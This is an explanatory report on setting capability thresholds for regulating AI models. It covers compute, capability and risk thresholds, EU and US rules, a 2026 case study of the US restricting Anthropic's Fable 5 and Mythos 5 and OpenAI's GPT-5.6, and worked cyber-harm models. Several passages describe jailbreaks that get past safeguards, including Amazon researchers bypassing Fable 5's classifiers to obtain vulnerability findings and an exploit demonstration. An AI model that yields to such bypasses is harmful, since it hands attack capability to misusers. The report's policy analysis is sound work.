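# How to set capability thresholds for regulating AI models so that comparable models are treated alike

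## What a capability threshold is, and what it means to treat comparable models alike

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra duties or restrictions apply to an AI model or the company that built it. The ability might be breaking into computer networks, giving usable help with a biological weapon, or working for long periods without human direction. Developers can largely release models below the threshold as they like, but they may have to report a model above it, test it, delay its release or keep it from some users.

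Regulators in other fields often use thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two American examples. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. A bank's assets are listed in its accounts, but an AI model's capabilities have to be tested, and two laboratories can test the same model and get different results. Two models with similar capabilities can also end up under different rules. In June 2026, a US government order led the developer Anthropic to take two models offline, although, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), other companies' models had the capability at issue.

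### Models, tests and forms of access

A general-purpose AI model learns from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and analysing images. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the ability of the most advanced models of its time. Definitions differ in how far a frontier model may lag behind the most advanced ones. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts any model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models no more than a year behind the state of the art.

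Both definitions are relative, so a model can drop out of the category when its rivals improve, even if it hasn't changed. Two equally capable models released two years apart can therefore carry different labels. A capability threshold avoids this if it is defined by something a model can do, such as completing a given kind of cyberattack unaided, without reference to other models.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) report in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 processor performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 53,000 such processors running for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure in European Union law.

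An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run under stated conditions. Testers might place a model in a simulated company network and record how far it gets in breaking in. Safeguards limit what users can get from a model, through refusals, filters, monitoring and identity checks, but they leave the underlying ability in place. A user who bypasses them with a "jailbreak" can still use that ability. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers bypassed safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts.

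Developers give people access in three main forms:

- **Through the company's service.** The model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or cut a user off.
- **For vetted users only.** The arrangement is the same, but the developer chooses who gets in. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) describes both forms side by side: Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely and tightly limited access to Mythos, the more advanced model behind it.
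- **As open weights.** The developer publishes the model's trained parameters. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and no one can recall it.

Open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the same *International AI Safety Report* update. An ability that one company restricts to vetted users may therefore appear fairly soon in an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw once it is released.

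### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold sets how much expected harm is too much. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, and a compute threshold by an amount of training compute.

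An example with invented figures shows how risk, capability and compute thresholds connect. Suppose a government decides that no AI model may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Nobody can measure a model against this risk threshold directly, so analysts ask which ability would raise the chance that much. They set the capability threshold at breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. Testing for this ability requires a trained model, skilled staff and some weeks of work, so testers cannot do it for every model on the market. The government therefore tells them to start with models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP, a number that developers can estimate before training begins. Training compute is then a proxy for the ability, which is itself a proxy for the risk of harm.

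Heim and Koessler link compute to risk through a chain of imperfect correlations, in which more compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several ways to raise ability without extra compute, including better data and new model designs. Compute thresholds also leave out the computing that a model uses when it runs, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds this gap in both the EU and US rules. Koessler and colleagues point out that harm also depends on the number, competence and willingness of malicious actors, and on how well society has prepared.

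Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A company that skips the first step and sets its capability thresholds for hacking and persuasion separately, without a common measure of harm, may tolerate far more danger from one than from the other.

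### First filter and cut-off

A first filter is an easily obtained measure used to pick out the models worth a full evaluation. A cut-off is the score on that evaluation at which a model counts as having passed the capability threshold, and it determines how the model is then treated.

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute should serve only as a filter. Their general principle is that cruder measures should trigger requirements that are cheaper to meet and less final. They find the same design in American environmental regulation, where assessors first check whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and only then carry out a thorough risk assessment.

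European law follows this pattern in part. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its provider takes on additional duties. Article 52, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its guide to the Act, lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold.

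Mistakes at the two stages have different consequences. A filter set too low wastes testers' time on harmless models. One set too high lets a dangerous model through untested, and even a well-chosen cut-off can't catch a model that nobody has measured. An error in the cut-off directly affects the developer and the public, because the cut-off determines which models are restricted. The worst arrangement is to use the filter as the cut-off. For example, a law that banned every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would treat a model that is very good at hacking the same as one that is mediocre at translation.

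### What "comparable" means

One way any rule that sets a threshold can go wrong is by treating similar models differently. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking and the government restricts only one. The restricted model's developer loses customers, and the public may gain very little, since anyone who wants the ability can get it from the other model. In risk assessment terms, the restricted model had little marginal risk, meaning it added little risk beyond what people could already do.

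A rule can also treat dissimilar models the same. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary code for the most advanced models, warned of this. They had written the chapter on the assumption that its duties would cover 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, many of them well behind the best.

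Checking a rule for either error requires knowing which models are similar, which depends on the ability being compared and the margin within which two models count as equal. Two models may tie at general programming but differ widely at finding security flaws, and for a rule about cyberattacks only the security result counts. A margin is needed because scores almost never match exactly, and a single model's score can shift from one run to the next. (Whether an observed difference is more than chance is a separate, statistical question.) The regulator needs to state the margin before it sees any results, because otherwise it could choose one that makes almost any pair look alike or unlike.

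The test conditions also need to be specified. Testers can bring out more of a model's ability by giving it tools, better prompts, extra training or a larger computing budget, which is called elicitation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise ability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If only one of two models gets this help, their scores are a poor guide to which is more capable. Testers also have to decide whether the safeguards are on or off, since a model that refuses to answer can look like one that is unable to.

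Two models are comparable if their relevant abilities differ by less than a margin stated in advance when both are tested under the same stated conditions. Suppose the margin is five points and three models score 48, 52 and 56. The middle model is comparable to each of the others, but the lowest and highest are not comparable to each other. Any cut-off between 48 and 56 therefore separates a comparable pair. In a crowded market, no single cut-off can entirely prevent this, so it matters a great deal how severe the consequences of crossing it are.

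The nearest thing to a working legal test is in an appendix to the Safety & Security Chapter, which lets providers do less for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The provider picks a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable, or one that was on the market before the Chapter came out. The new model qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- the provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question;
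- the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general ability and of the specific dangerous ability;
- the provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The provider must also allow a safety margin for measurement error and for what it does not know about the reference model. One benefit of qualifying is exemption from independent external evaluation.

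A talk on the code, *The EU Code of Practice*, explains the idea with a company that trains large, medium and small versions of a model together, shows that the largest is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the others. This works well within one company but is much harder between rivals, who are the parties to most disputes about unequal treatment. The provider needs good visibility into the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and it will seldom have that for a competitor's model.

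### Possible grounds for treating equally able models differently

Equal ability does not settle the matter, since the same ability can lead to different amounts of harm. Four differences come up repeatedly as reasons for unequal treatment:

- **Safeguards.** One model may refuse dangerous requests reliably while another gives way to a simple trick.
- **Form of release.** A developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own service. It cannot do so with open weights.
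- **Number of users.** A fault or a jailbreak in a model with hundreds of millions of users has a wider reach than the same fault in a little-used one.
- **The developer's conduct.** Companies differ in how well they protect a model from theft, how they use it internally and whether their safety claims hold up. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation for this reason.

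Most of these have some basis in existing rules. The Safety & Security Chapter lists release strategy, the number of users, weak security and how easily attackers can remove a model's guardrails as possible sources of systemic risk. The same considerations can also support treating models of unequal ability alike. Anthropic took that position on Fable 5 in June 2026, when it said that its safeguards reduced the model's risks to a level comparable with those of models already in use across the industry.

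### Who sets thresholds, and what passing one leads to

Legislatures, the European Commission, security agencies and the developers themselves all set thresholds today, and they use different measures.

| Who sets the line | What the line is | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU legislature | Ability matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
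| European Commission | Can amend the EU thresholds or designate a model itself | The same duties |
| California | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers above $500 million in annual revenue | For the larger developers, a published safety framework and incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified level of cyber ability | The label "covered frontier model" and a request for early government access |
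| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Abilities named in each company's own safety framework | Stronger security and release controls |

New York has adopted California's compute and revenue figures. The NSA's role comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued in June 2026. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. Developers can decline to hand over a model, but they cannot opt out of having it labeled a covered frontier model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the agency decides by a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

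The consequences of passing a threshold range from a reporting duty to removal from the market. Under Commission guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU's compute threshold. A heavier consequence is testing by the developer, an outside evaluator or a government. The American order provides for up to 30 days of government access before a developer releases a covered model to other trusted partners. Such testing can lead to delay and restricted access. In June 2026 OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites a report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

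Rules about who may use a model are still uncommon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the main thresholds in law and company policy set out what developers must do, but barely address who may obtain the capability. A ban is the most severe outcome, and it can be imposed without any threshold. The directive against Anthropic's models was issued under export-control powers on 12 June 2026, seven weeks before the NSA's cyber threshold was due.

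## How comparable models were treated differently in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and it asked OpenAI to hold back a third. Several models that could do some of the same hacking work stayed on sale. The government had not yet set a threshold when it took these steps. Some of its reasons concerned the models and others concerned Anthropic's behaviour, and much of the evidence is secret or disputed.

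Officials grew more concerned about AI and hacking after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic withheld it from the public because it feared misuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have since introduced more models with similar abilities, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

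*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the company is contesting in court. Some observers therefore suspected that the June measures were a punishment.

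### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. Under the order, the NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

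The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the industry. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development would be covered. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

The last clause of the order's section on frontier models (Section 3) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to what agencies may do under that section, and another clause preserves the powers that departments already hold under other laws. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce against the government in court, so a developer that objects to the "covered" label cannot sue based on the order alone.

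### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

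Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. White House officials asked the NSA to help review the finding. The agency replied that it believed users could remove Fable's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

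Accounts of the next day conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Anthropic received the formal directive at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

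The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, including the company's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Other specialists doubted that it applied. Customers usually use an AI model over the internet without receiving a copy, and the export regulations do not control remote access.

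The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, saw the directive as the same mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier. That fairly describes its effect, at least for these two models. But the two measures were legally separate, because the directive rested on the 2018 Act and the order's disclaimer did not apply to it.

### OpenAI's limited preview and the end of the controls

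On 25 June, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. The next day it opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

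OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. In practice, the company passed names to the government, which gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer networks.

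Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The government lifted the remaining export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company admitted in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

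GPT-5.6 also went through a government evaluation. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carried it out, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

### Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5

Anthropic's main objection was that Amazon's technique had revealed nothing special. The company said on 12 June that the demonstration it had seen found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any bypass.

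By the end of the month, Anthropic had more detailed results showing that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic tested at least eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and all of them could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk, and withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to keep this ability from attackers, who could have used GPT-5.5 instead. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the outcome, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

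The results do not show that GPT-5.5 was as capable as the model underneath Fable 5, because two models can both solve an easy problem and differ greatly on hard ones. Anthropic itself maintains that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model. Its argument depends on the bypass being narrow, giving users access only to routine abilities and not to the full strength of Mythos.

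Officials described a much bigger problem. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, the more advanced model. If so, Anthropic had in effect put Mythos 5 on general sale, and GPT-5.5 was the wrong comparison.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of the bypass, though not conclusively. A classifier aimed at one described behaviour was enough to settle the matter, and it would have been a poor remedy if the technique had unlocked everything. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. However, the NSA thought users could remove the guardrails, and it may have had evidence that outsiders have not seen. An Amazon spokesperson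 said the company does not share the details of such discussions with governments.

### The reasons officials gave

The first public reason for the block was a claimed jailbreak. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official who said the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and Anthropic would not pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. That argument would apply equally to any other model with the same hacking ability.

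Lutnick's letter raised a different danger, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the limits were motivated partly by suspicions that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that the company had given Mythos to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. In the same article, a source close to Anthropic said that the entity was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without being threatened.

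Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. One cited the company's "recklessness" and a loss of trust in comments to Fox Business. Others said that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's requests and that the administration had acted reluctantly. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

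People close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this. They said that the company had never refused to fix a problem and that the government's first call included no details it could act on. Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable. A week after the directive, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see it as a security threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

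On 13 June The Information reported that the White House had no plan to extend the export controls to other AI companies. According to Digital Today's summary of the report, an official said the controls stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to fix vulnerabilities. Yet Jassy had reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. That detail comes from The Executive Brief's *Andy Jassy tipped Scott Bessent, and Howard Lutnick pulled Anthropic’s frontier models*, a digest of other outlets' reporting.

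On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for security work. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found no clear reason why OpenAI could go ahead, and neither the White House nor OpenAI responded to its questions. The request to limit GPT-5.6 became public three days later.

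The table sets out how the five models compare. Much of the evidence on ability and safeguards comes from the developers.

| Model | Cyber ability in public tests | Safeguards | Restriction | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% on CyberGym; the best model at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Anthropic | Fewer than Fable 5, but for vetted partners only | Export controls from 12 June; open to more than 100 US institutions from 26 June; controls lifted 30 June | Possible foreign military use; suspected access by a China-linked group |
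| Fable 5 | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 | Classifiers, monitoring and trained refusals; no universal jailbreak found before launch | Export controls from 12 to 30 June | The bypass, possible foreign military use and Anthropic's conduct |
| GPT-5.5 | Found the flaws in Amazon's report and reproduced the exploit, in Anthropic's tests | No bypass needed for such flaws, according to Anthropic | None reported | None |
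| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% on CyberGym | Not covered in the reporting on the dispute | None reported at its June update | No comment |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model | Competitive with the earlier Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws | Trained refusals, classifiers, account reviews | About 20 companies from 26 June; broad release 9 July | Security concerns while the framework was unfinished |

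### Which differences could justify the treatment

The CyberGym scores are the closest thing to a public like-for-like comparison. GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5 are 1.8 points apart, so a regulator using a five-point margin would call them comparable on this test. But CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw, which is easier than discovering a new one and turning it into a working attack, the ability that had caused alarm in April. The scores also do not show whether both models had the same tools and computing budget.

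GPT-5.6 Sol was probably a little weaker than Mythos 5. OpenAI compared it with the older Mythos Preview, and Roytburg and Nolan judged that it lagged slightly behind Mythos 5. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "Critical" level in its own safety framework. The regulator could reasonably have treated the two models differently on this evidence if it had set a cut-off between them, but in June it had no cut-off.

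The restrictions were similar in length but differed much more in their legal terms. Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview. Anthropic had to recall a product that customers were already using, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. OpenAI accepted a request before its launch, although it had just seen what could happen to a company that resisted. The Center for American Progress argues that this threat made OpenAI's cooperation voluntary in name only.

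A serious failure of safeguards could have justified restricting Fable 5, but it cannot explain why the government also restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately given fewer safeguards and offered only to vetted partners. Fear of foreign access is a better explanation. It also fits the order in which access returned, since approved American institutions regained the less protected Mythos 5 before the public regained Fable 5. But a ban on all foreign nationals was far broader than a concern about China required. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, pointed out that the ban shut out Britain and every other ally while the administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China.

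Conduct is harder to assess. A regulator has good reason to step in if a developer refuses to repair a dangerous flaw, because the danger remains. But the two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused anything. The complaint that it failed to honour the executive order is also weak, because the order's framework was voluntary and did not yet exist. Regulators who punish conduct have to tell companies beforehand what they must do.

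The government may have been punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection, and a White House official called the Pentagon dispute completely unrelated. Ball said he could not tell whether the government was waging a legal campaign against one company or being extremely cautious about national security. The later request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Critics of Anthropic thought the government had acted because it believed the company's own advertising that its model was dangerous. Even the Center for American Progress, which condemns the emerging system as a whole, accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate.

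The charge of unequal treatment is therefore strongest when Fable 5 is compared with GPT-5.5. If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the government withdrew Fable 5 for something that GPT-5.5 did freely, and officials have published nothing to rebut this. The charge is weaker for Mythos 5, which may have been the most capable model on the market and had a history of disputed foreign access. The government did not ignore GPT-5.6, but treated it more leniently than Fable 5.

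### The framework of August 2026

The agencies' 60 days ran out at the start of August. On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline, but the administration would not reveal its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the cyber tests, and the administration treats the threshold as classified too, but the order does not require the framework itself to be secret. The official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

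The next day White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of its contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, and open-weight models are exempt. During the review, which lasts up to 30 days, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review and want models that are nearly ready for release.

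The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", according to the same sources. If officials take "state-of-the-art" to mean close to the best model available at the time, a company that matched Mythos 5 a year later might escape review, even though its model could do the same damage. The sources also said that many companies with less advanced systems were likely to be left out.

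Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some observers think the exemption for open-weight models could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Smaller and open-source laboratories worry that the framework could instead steer customers towards "government-approved" closed models. Companies that were not at the meeting do not know the terms, and the public does not know which "trusted partners" will get early access. Early access to a powerful hacking model is valuable to a security firm, so the choice of partners can favour some businesses over others even if the threshold treats every developer alike.

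Because of this secrecy, outsiders also cannot check the June decisions against the standard that followed them. They cannot tell whether Fable 5, GPT-5.5-Cyber or GPT-5.6 would have passed the NSA's threshold, how close each would have been to it, or whether the agency would have tested them with their safeguards on. Nor can they tell what margin of error the agency allows, if any.

CAISI had tested models from both companies, so its findings might have filled part of this gap. But in June there were reports that the government had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and US Senator Budd asked about these reports in the *CAISI Letter* (2026). Without published findings, outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view of Fable's safeguards.

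In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say which companies were in the programme or whether any had handed over an unreleased model, and Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running. The NSA also has its own interest in these systems. It was already using versions of Mythos experimentally, and parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute.

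## Working back from a harm to a capability threshold

When US officials restricted Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026, they had not said publicly how much extra harm from cyberattacks would be too much. Without such a figure, it is hard to tell whether a capability threshold is in the right place, or whether two models on opposite sides of it differ in a way that matters.

Koessler and colleagues propose that a regulator or company first decide how much risk it will accept. It would then build a risk model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and use this risk model to find the abilities that would push risk above the accepted level without added safeguards. When the paper was written in 2024, companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. That can make thresholds too strict,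 because an ability may be unlikely to cause harm if attackers have no access to the model or society has strengthened its defences.

### Naming the harm and finding the bottleneck

The harm has to be specific, because the risk limit depends on how much the harm covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, which used to have separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The industry later switched to one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. A regulator that sets separate limits for ransomware, power cuts and data theft likewise has to make each one stricter than a single limit for all cyberattacks.

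The period over which harm is counted also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months may suit companies' planning, but point out that this would leave out harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, recommend that developers count harm over 6 to 12 months, because open-weight models are about six months behind the leading models and attackers can switch to them once they catch up.

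The next task is to divide the path to harm into steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to state their assumptions about attackers' skills, tools and resources. Analysts typically start with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, and look for the steps where AI would make the most difference.

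Halstead and Righetti work back from the harm done by worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. They estimate that two worms released in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. Both used exploits that the NSA had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. Attackers used the exploits within two months of the leak, which suggests that obtaining them had been the main obstacle and the rest of the work was much easier.

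Halstead and Righetti call such tools "elite exploits". An elite exploit lets an attacker run code remotely with at least administrator privileges, requires no action by the victim, and works on more than 10 million systems. Evaluators can test whether a model helps people develop one. Espionage and attacks on infrastructure are harder to reduce to one test because they depend on a much broader set of skills.

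### A worked example

The basic formula is:

**Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success**

Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 200 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $100 million. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Expected harm is 200 × 0.01 × $100 million, or $200 million a year. If a new AI model raises the chance of success to 3%, expected harm rises to $600 million.

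The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. The attackers might have a 20% chance of getting into a network, then a 25% chance of spreading through it, then a 20% chance of locking the data before anyone notices. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of success. A model that raises the chance of getting in from 20% to 60% triples the overall chance, to 3%. If attackers already succeeded at a step 90% of the time, even perfect help with it would raise the overall chance by only a ninth. Analysts therefore concentrate on the steps where most attacks fail.

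Now suppose the government will tolerate $150 million of added harm a year. Total expected harm may then reach $350 million, and the highest tolerable chance of success is:

**1% + $150 million ÷ (200 × $100 million) = 1.75%**

A model that raised attackers' success rate to 3% would be well over the 1.75% limit. The government still has to turn that limit into something testers can observe. It might ask experts how often attackers would succeed using models of different abilities. Suppose they answer 1.4% for a model that can solve hacking tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and 2.2% for one that can solve ten-hour tasks. The capability threshold then belongs between one-hour and ten-hour tasks, and testers need tasks of intermediate difficulty to place it more exactly.

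A model may also change the other factors. If it makes attacks so cheap that attempts rise from 200 to 300, the tolerable chance of success falls to about 1.17%. A threshold based only on the quality of attacks would not reflect this change.

### Quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a fuller version of the formula to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker, and divides the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics.

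One of the nine scenarios is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. The researchers first estimate the harm without significant help from AI. They assume about 700 groups rent ransomware from its makers, and about 200 of these have the relevant size and skill. They estimate that 40% of those 200 attack companies of the chosen size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of the groups that do both get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 groups (range 1 to 40), each making about 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500). The central figures give 2,000 attempts a year. The two low figures give 75 and the two high ones give 20,000, although either extreme is unlikely.

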